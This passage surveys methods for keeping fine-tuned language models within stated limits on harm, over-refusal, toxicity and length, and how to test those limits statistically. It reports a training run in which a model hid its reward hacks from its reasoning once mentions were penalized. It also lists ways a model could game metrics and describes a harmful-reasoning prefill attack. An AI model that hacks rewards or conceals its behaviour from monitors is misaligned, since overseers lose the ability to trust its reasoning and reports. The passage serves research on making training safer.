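Kim and Kumar first gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models. The models' reasoning rarely explored a harmful interpretation, but when it did, the final answer tended to be more harmful. They wanted reasoning that could explore such an interpretation and still end in a safe answer, as a good mathematician can try a wrong approach and recover.

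For a harmful prompt, an automated moderation tool scores the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ for harm, and the rewards are

$$r_{\text{reasoning}} = \min\big(\text{harm}(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{harm}(y).$$

The 0.3 is a cap that removes any reward for more extreme reasoning. For harmless prompts, the reward is the helpfulness of the answer.

The first version applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. Answers to harmful prompts soon became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where helpfulness fell. The second version skipped responses whose answers already had the highest safety score. The reasoning became less harmful, although the reward was meant to encourage the opposite. The final version applied each reward only to the tokens it concerned, with separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer.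 This kept answers safe and let the reasoning become more exploratory while keeping it under control.

The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, reached a combined score of 0.930, compared with 0.892 when training used the answer reward alone and 0.910 when the whole response received the summed reward. An earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909. The comparison between the three training methods is reasonably fair because the parameters were averaged over four runs for each method.

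The score itself is less suitable for checking limits. It combines the share of attacks that failed, $s$, with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, $a$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2 + a^2}{2}}.$$

A model that refuses everything still gets a combined safety and compliance score of 0.71. A score of 0.93 could mean 93% on both measures, or 100% on safety and 85% on compliance. Uneven results also score higher than even ones with the same average. A trainer with a 2% limit on refusals would need the two numbers separately.

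Kim and Kumar also replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. SEAR's answers averaged safety scores of 0.901 and 0.815 on two sets of prompts, compared with 0.894 and 0.798 for the model trained on the summed rewards. Separating the rewards therefore helped only slightly against this attack.

The method limits neither harm nor refusal, but a trainer could add a multiplier for each to the rewards for the answers. The trainer would also have to decide whether limits on harm and toxicity cover the reasoning. If users can read the reasoning, rewarding it when it is harmful could violate the limits even when every final answer is safe.

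### Projecting out the refusal direction

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) attributes over-refusal to the gradient updates in supervised safety training. Different harmful requests produce similar gradients because their target answers are all refusals, and these gradients add up along a few directions. Moving the model in those directions also makes it more likely to refuse harmless requests worded like harmful ones, even when the training data contain the correct answers to them.

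Their method, GOAL, first computes the gradients for a set of harmful requests and finds the ten directions that account for most of them. During training, it removes those directions from the gradient $g$ of any harmless request that models tend to refuse:

$$\tilde g = g - VV^\top g,$$

where the columns of $V$ are the ten directions. If there were only one refusal direction, $(1, 0)$, and the gradient were $(0.6, 0.8)$, the projected gradient would be $(0, 0.8)$. A small step would then reduce the loss on that request by 64% as much as before, but without moving the model along the refusal direction. GOAL leaves the gradients of harmful requests unchanged, so these still push the model toward refusal.

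The method also adds a loss that separates the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests. This targets the kind of overlap that Zhang and colleagues found.

Chen and colleagues trained three older chat models on only 500 examples: 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that look harmful. The first two columns of results give the share of harmless requests that each model answered on two over-refusal tests, OR-Bench-Hard and OKTest. Some of the training examples came from OR-Bench-Hard, but those were not used in the test. None came from OKTest. The last column gives the safety score on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests.

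| Model | Training | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | None | 62% | 64% | 90% |
| Gemma-7B | Ordinary | 58% | 75% | 96% |
| Gemma-7B | GOAL | 70% | 87% | 97% |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 26% | 76% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | Ordinary | 66% | 92% | 96% |
| Llama-2-7B | GOAL | 77% | 97% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | None | 20% | 72% | 96% |
| Llama-2-13B | Ordinary | 59% | 94% | 97% |
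| Llama-2-13B | GOAL | 73% | 97% | 97% |

For the Llama models, most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on data that included harmless requests of this kind. GOAL added another 11 to 14 percentage points on OR-Bench-Hard. On Llama-2-7B, the projection alone reached 72% and the separation loss alone 69%, so both parts contributed.

The models in these results still refuse at least 3% of harmless requests, and at least 23% on OR-Bench-Hard. These tests consist of requests that look suspicious, so the rates would be lower in ordinary use. But a trainer using GOAL cannot set a target rate, such as 2%. Entesari and Fazlyab's method changes updates only when a stated limit is at risk, whereas GOAL applies the same projection throughout. GOAL could be a useful first step before a trainer adds multipliers, since it makes it more likely that some model can meet both limits.

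### Toxicity

There is little evidence on limiting toxicity during fine-tuning. Many methods include toxicity in a broader measure of harm, as Safe RLHF does with offensive language. Recent work that targets toxicity specifically tends to reduce it without keeping it below a stated level.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) deals with supervised training on data that contain toxic text, such as unfiltered social media posts. The goal is for the model to learn the information in the posts without becoming more toxic. A small classifier, called a probe, estimates the probability that the model's internal activations are toxic, and training penalizes high estimates. The probe stays fixed during training.

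The objective penalizes toxicity but does not specify an acceptable rate. The method averages the activations over all tokens in a batch before the probe scores them, so a short toxic passage may have little effect on the score. Because the penalty applies to activations, the model could learn to produce activations that the probe scores as non-toxic while still writing toxic text. A trainer would therefore need to score the model's replies with a different classifier.

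*CausalDetox* (2026) fine-tunes only the attention heads that seem most responsible for toxic output. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. Fine-tuning 18 heads of LLaMA-3-8B lowered its toxicity score on the ToxiGen dataset from 0.2499 to 0.2200, and steering the model's activations during generation lowered it further, to 0.1689. By these numbers, fine-tuning accounts for only 37% of the reduction, although the paper credits it with most. The score is an average from a test designed to provoke toxicity, so neither result shows whether the model would meet a limit such as toxic output in at most 0.1% of all replies.

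Reducing toxicity can also distort meaning. *AMEND* (2026) describes how, when systems that rewrite toxic text are judged by a weighted score, a polite and fluent sentence on a different subject can score higher than a faithful rewrite that is still slightly rude. Suppose the weights are 0.55 for low toxicity (1 minus toxicity), 0.30 for preserving the meaning and 0.15 for fluency. An off-topic rewrite with toxicity of 0, meaning of 0.1 and fluency of 1 scores 0.73, while a faithful one with values of 0.4, 0.85 and 0.9 scores 0.72.

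*AMEND* uses these weights, but first rejects any rewrite with a meaning score below 0.72 or a fluency score below 0.70. These hard limits restrict the loss of meaning and fluency that reducing toxicity tends to cause. The system applies them when choosing among finished rewrites, but a trainer could use the same rule in a fine-tuning reward. For an assistant, the equivalent protection is a refusal test whose harmless requests include some that legitimately involve offensive language, such as moderating comments or translating an insult.

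When only 0.1% of replies are toxic, most batches contain none, so a multiplier for toxicity gets a clearer signal from prompts that tend to provoke it. If such prompts make up 1% of real requests and account for almost all toxic replies, a limit of 0.1% on all replies is equivalent to a limit of 10% on replies to these prompts. With 500 of them per batch and a true rate at the limit, the measured rate is typically off by about 13% of the limit, compared with about 140% for ordinary prompts. But the conversion depends on the 1% estimate. If provocative requests are actually twice as common, a model that just meets the 10% limit will produce twice the permitted share of toxic replies.

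## Checking that the limit holds after training

Whichever method the trainer used, the finished model needs a test on prompts kept out of training. A toxicity rate of 0.1% and a mean length of 400 tokens in the training log don't establish that the finished model meets those limits. The trainer collected those figures on prompts the model was learning from, while the model was still changing. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data, and they note that requirements enforced with penalties may not carry over any better.

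### How many responses the test needs

Suppose the finished model gives no toxic replies to 500 new prompts. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would manage that 61% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the rate is any lower. In general, a model exactly at the limit produces $n$ clean replies in a row with probability $0.999^n$. For 95% confidence, this has to be at most 5%, which requires

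$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995.$$

About 3,000 replies with no toxic ones are therefore enough to support the claim. If the trainer allows a few violations, the test has to be larger. The last two columns give the chance that a model passes when its true rate is below the limit.

| Toxic replies allowed | Replies needed | Passes if true rate is 0.05% | Passes if true rate is 0.02% |
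|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 87% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 98% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

The smallest test takes little work to run, but a model with half the permitted toxicity fails it almost four times out of five. A trainer who expects to be close to the limit should run the larger test or train for a lower toxicity rate.

The trainer has to choose the row before looking at any results. If the trainer tests 3,000 replies but extends the test to 4,700 whenever exactly one of them is toxic, a model exactly at the limit has a second chance to pass, and it will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. Testing many checkpoints (saved versions of the model) also raises the chance of a pass. If ten checkpoints are all exactly at the limit and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%.

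The 2% limit on refusing harmless requests requires sample sizes about a twentieth of those in the table, so 150 requests are enough if none are refused, or 850 if at most ten are. For a mean, the margin of error depends on how much the values vary. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, the margin for 2,500 replies is $1.645 \times 300/\sqrt{2500} \approx 10$ tokens, so a measured mean of 390 or less supports a limit of 400.

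Passing an official test can require less evidence than this. The Chinese test accepts a model that answers up to 15 of 300 clearly harmful questions. A model with a true answer rate of 6%, above the 5% limit, would still pass more than a quarter of the time. The trainer could be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5% only if the model answered no more than eight of the 300.

These calculations treat every reply as an independent observation. But a prompt that provokes one toxic reply will probably provoke others, so five replies to each of 600 prompts provide less information than one reply to each of 3,000 prompts.

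The test needs far fewer replies if it uses prompts chosen to provoke toxicity. At the equivalent limit of 10% from the earlier example, 29 clean replies are enough. If such prompts could be twice as common as the trainer estimates, the limit has to be 5% and the test needs 59 clean replies.

### A tighter limit in training and a separate test

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* builds such a test into the method, called HC-RLHF. The trainer first divides the prompts into a training set and a test set. Training then uses a Lagrange multiplier, as in Safe RLHF, but with a tighter limit. If $\bar c$ is the mean cost, $s$ its standard deviation across responses and $d$ the limit, training aims for

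$$\bar c + K s \le d, \qquad K = \frac{4\,t_B}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{2\,t_n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $B$ is the batch size, $n$ is the number of test prompts, and $t_B$ and $t_n$ are values from Student's t-distribution, both about 1.3 at 90% confidence. The factors of 4 and 2 worked well in practice.

After training, the model answers the test prompts and passes if

$$\bar c + \frac{t_n\, s}{\sqrt{n}} \le d.$$

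If the trained model fails the check, the procedure returns no model, and the trainer can go back to the starting model. In the proof, this outcome is safe by definition, although the starting model might exceed the limit.

Training uses a tighter limit because a model whose true mean cost was exactly at the real limit would usually fail the test, which is designed to pass such a model only 10% of the time. Suppose that costs have a standard deviation of 5, that a training batch contains 128 responses and that there are 4,000 test prompts. To pass, the model's measured mean must be at least 0.1 below the real limit. The training constraint requires a mean about 2.5 below it, so the model has a lot of room to spare if training succeeds. Most of the difference between the two margins comes from the small training batches.

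The whole procedure is guaranteed to return a model over the limit at most 10% of the time. This doesn't mean that a model that passed has a 90% chance of being within the limit. If all of a trainer's candidates were slightly over the limit, up to one in ten would pass, and every model that passed would still exceed it.

In the main check of the guarantee, the researchers ran the method 30 times on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, drawing 1,000 training prompts each time. None of the resulting models exceeded the limit on a large separate set. By the same calculation as for toxic replies, zero failures in 30 runs supports a failure rate below 9.5%, just under the promised 10%. However, the runs resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed its test, so the experiment shows that the tighter training limit worked, but not whether the test would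 reject a bad model.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with 72,000 training examples and 4,000 for the test.

| Limit on mean cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF within limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF within limit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

There was only one run per limit. The pattern is what one would expect from training with a margin, and a trainer could probably get much of the benefit by running ordinary Safe RLHF with a stricter limit than the one the model has to meet.

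The stricter method did not appear less helpful. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4o mini judged the stricter method's response more helpful in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's more helpful in 30. For harmlessness, the counts were 46 and 29. A tighter limit would be unlikely to raise helpfulness by itself, so other differences in training may have contributed.

The guarantee covers only the average cost, so individual responses can still exceed the limit. By the cost model's own scores, 1 to 3% of the HC-RLHF models' responses were over a limit of zero. The cost model also learned only from comparisons, so its zero point is arbitrary and a limit of 0 or −12 does not correspond to any particular amount of harm. The statistics would be just as valid for a cost model with a meaningful zero, such as Safe RLHF's, so a trainer should use that kind.

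The t-test is also unsuitable for rare violations scored as yes or no. If ten replies are all clean, their standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound is zero and the model passes a 0.1% limit after ten replies. The paper gives Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that doesn't assume a normal distribution. But at 95% confidence it would require about 1.5 million replies for this limit, even if none of them were toxic. The exact calculation that gave 3,000 is safe and needs far fewer replies.

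### When the prompts change

HC-RLHF assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the test, and the paper acknowledges that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase requests to evade detection. A limit can also hold less well when the prompts and settings change, as happened with LACONIC, which adapts a multiplier to keep mean length within a token budget. Liu and colleagues report that mean length stayed near the budget during training once it had stabilized, but was higher in tests at every budget.

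| Budget | AIME 2024 | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | Average | Over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3,976 | 1,556 | 1,869 | 2,448 | 2,462 | 23% |
| 1,750 | 3,803 | 1,516 | 2,059 | 2,261 | 2,410 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 3,458 | 1,353 | 1,582 | 2,084 | 2,119 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 2,665 | 1,049 | 1,189 | 1,669 | 1,643 | 64% |

The difficulty of the test sets explains part of this. The average gives each benchmark the same weight, so AIME's 30 hard competition problems count for a quarter of it. Without AIME, the model trained with a 2,000-token budget averages 1,958 tokens, which is within budget, but the model trained with a 1,000-token budget averages 1,302, which is still 30% over.

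The generation limit is another likely cause. Training cut off responses at 4,000 tokens, while the tests allowed 32,000. A response that would have run to 16,000 tokens therefore counted as 4,000 in training, both in the penalty and in the mean that adjusts the multiplier. Suppose that 96% of responses average 1,900 tokens and the other 4% run on until something stops them. The mean in training is

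$$0.96 \times 1900 + 0.04 \times 4000 = 1984,$$

which is within a budget of 2,000. If the long responses reach 16,000 tokens in the test, the mean becomes

$$0.96 \times 1900 + 0.04 \times 16000 = 2464.$$

This example uses invented numbers, but it shows that a small share of very long responses could produce the whole 23% overshoot with no change in the prompts. The AIME average of 3,976 tokens also suggests that some responses ran well past 4,000, since others were presumably shorter.

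The published averages don't separate the two causes. Two more tests would:

- **New problems from the training source, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.** Any overshoot here comes from the cutoff.
- **The four benchmarks, with a limit of 4,000 tokens.** Any overshoot here comes from the harder problems.

Changing the prompts can also shorten responses. On three sets of general knowledge and logic questions, LACONIC's responses averaged 1,196 tokens, ranging from 497 on MMLU's broad exam questions to 1,923 on law school admission questions. A trainer would conclude that the budget was far too loose or that the method had failed, depending on whether they tested on MMLU or AIME.

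For the assistant with a limit of 400 tokens, the test prompts should be a random sample of recent requests, and the generation limit should be the same one users will get. If the mix of requests is likely to change, the trainer can also report the mean length for each type of request, so others can work out which mixes would break the 400-token limit.

### When the model satisfies only the measure

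A larger sample of the right prompts doesn't help if the score no longer reflects the property the trainer cares about. Training makes whatever changes improve the score most easily, and these may alter the wording of a response but not its substance.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, the frequency of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026),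 as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

If the features track the number of hacks, these figures imply roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who watched only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though hacking had increased.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty affected how often the model hacked, because hacks might have become more common even without it. The run was also small, and Google did not release the resulting model. Google cites the incident to explain why it does not penalize what a model writes in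 its reasoning.

Google did not test whether a limit would have worked better than a penalty, so the rest of this comparison is inference. Suppose that a shortcut raises the reward by 0.3, leaving it out of the reasoning lowers the reward by 0.01, and the trainer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | $0.3 - \lambda$ |
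| Takes the shortcut silently | 0.29 |
| Does the task properly | 0 |

Once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.01, the silent shortcut is the best choice, and raising $\lambda$ further never makes it better to do the task properly. The model has the same three options when a multiplier sets the penalty. If the limit allows mentions in 5% of responses, the multiplier rises until mentions fall to 5%, and the model takes the remaining shortcuts without mentioning them. A hard cap that gives zero reward to any response mentioning a shortcut also doesn't penalize the silent shortcut.

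A multiplier could even be worse than a weak fixed penalty. With a fixed coefficient of 0.005, the model would still score higher by mentioning the shortcut than by hiding it, so the trainer could keep reading about it in the reasoning. The multiplier would also start at 0.005, but it would keep rising as long as mentions were over the limit, and could eventually make hiding the shortcut score higher.

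If the model already mentions shortcuts in its reasoning less often than the limit allows, the multiplier stays at zero and the limit does not encourage the model to hide them, whereas a fixed penalty applies to every mention. This is a reason not to set limits tighter than necessary. It is more effective to measure the shortcuts themselves, for example by running submitted code on tests the model has not seen, and to leave the reasoning out of the reward so that it remains useful for monitoring.

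The properties in the running example offer similar opportunities. The examples in this table are possibilities to check for and not reported results.

| Property | A cheap way to lower the measured cost | A separate check |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Asking the user a question instead of answering | Tokens per completed conversation |
| Over-refusal | Giving a vague answer that contains no refusal | Helpfulness ratings for the same requests |
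| Refusal of harmful requests | Opening with a refusal, then answering | A score for how much real help the reply gives |
| Toxicity | Using insults that the classifier does not recognize | A second classifier, and people reading samples |

The separate check should not be used in training or in choosing between checkpoints, because it would then become another target. It also has limited statistical power for rare properties. If people read 300 random replies and find no toxic ones, they can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1%, which is ten times the limit. They will probably learn more by reading the replies that scored just below the classifier's cutoff.

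A yes-or-no score can also miss a change even without gaming. Entesari and Fazlyab count a response as harmful when a classifier gives it a probability of harm above 0.4. By that measure, the rate of harmful responses barely changed when they fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the mathematics task with filtered updates, but the 90th percentile of the harm probability rose from 0.78 to 0.86. The increases in this percentile were not much larger than the variation between runs, but they occurred on all three tasks. Reporting a high percentile alongside the rate takes no extra work and would show whether the worst responses are getting worse.

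### What to record

A written limit is useful to other people only if they can see whether the model met it. Ramirez and colleagues describe a stated level as a claim that is either true or false, and that others can therefore check and contest. To do so, others need to know both the result and how the trainer measured the property. A record for the limit on over-refusal might look like the following, in which the figures are invented.

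| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Limit and source | At most 2% of harmless requests refused; customer contract |
| Statistic | Share of replies, one per request; named classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 |
| Test set | 1,500 requests sampled from last month's traffic, none used in training |
| Generation settings | Same system prompt, temperature and length limit as in use |
| Final multiplier | 1.4 reward points per refusal, averaged over the last 50 steps; ceiling of 5 |
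| Held-out result | 17 refusals (1.1%); 95% upper bound of 1.7% |
| Earlier attempts | Two checkpoints failed on other test sets |
| Relaxations | Internal target of 1% dropped at step 400; contract limit unchanged |

The final multiplier lets a reader judge how much the limit affected the reward. At 1.4 points per refusal, tightening the limit by one percentage point would lower the average reward by roughly 0.014 points. A multiplier of zero means that the limit was not restricting the model by the end of training, while a multiplier at its ceiling means that the model may not have met the limit. The trainer should record every coefficient tried and the resulting refusal rate for a fixed penalty, and the share of training responses that broke the cap for a hard cap.

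The upper bound matters more than the measured rate, because a rate of 1.1% could come from 17 refusals in 1,500 requests or from 1 refusal in 90. With only 90 requests, the upper bound would be about 5%, well over the limit.

The record should include failed attempts, because each attempt is another chance for a model that violates the limit to pass. A trainer who retrains after a failure should use new test prompts, or at least state that the prompts are the same, because the failed test influenced the trainer's later choices even if the model never trained on those prompts.

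The record is most likely to be incomplete in its list of relaxations of the limit. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% is easy to notice, but the trainer could also make it easier to meet by raising the classifier's cutoff, removing a difficult group of requests from the test set, or no longer counting partial refusals. Each change may be justified. For example, a classifier that flags harmless replies needs correcting. The record should give the date and reason for each change, along with the result under the old rule, so that a reader can see whether the model improved or the score improved only because the rule changed.
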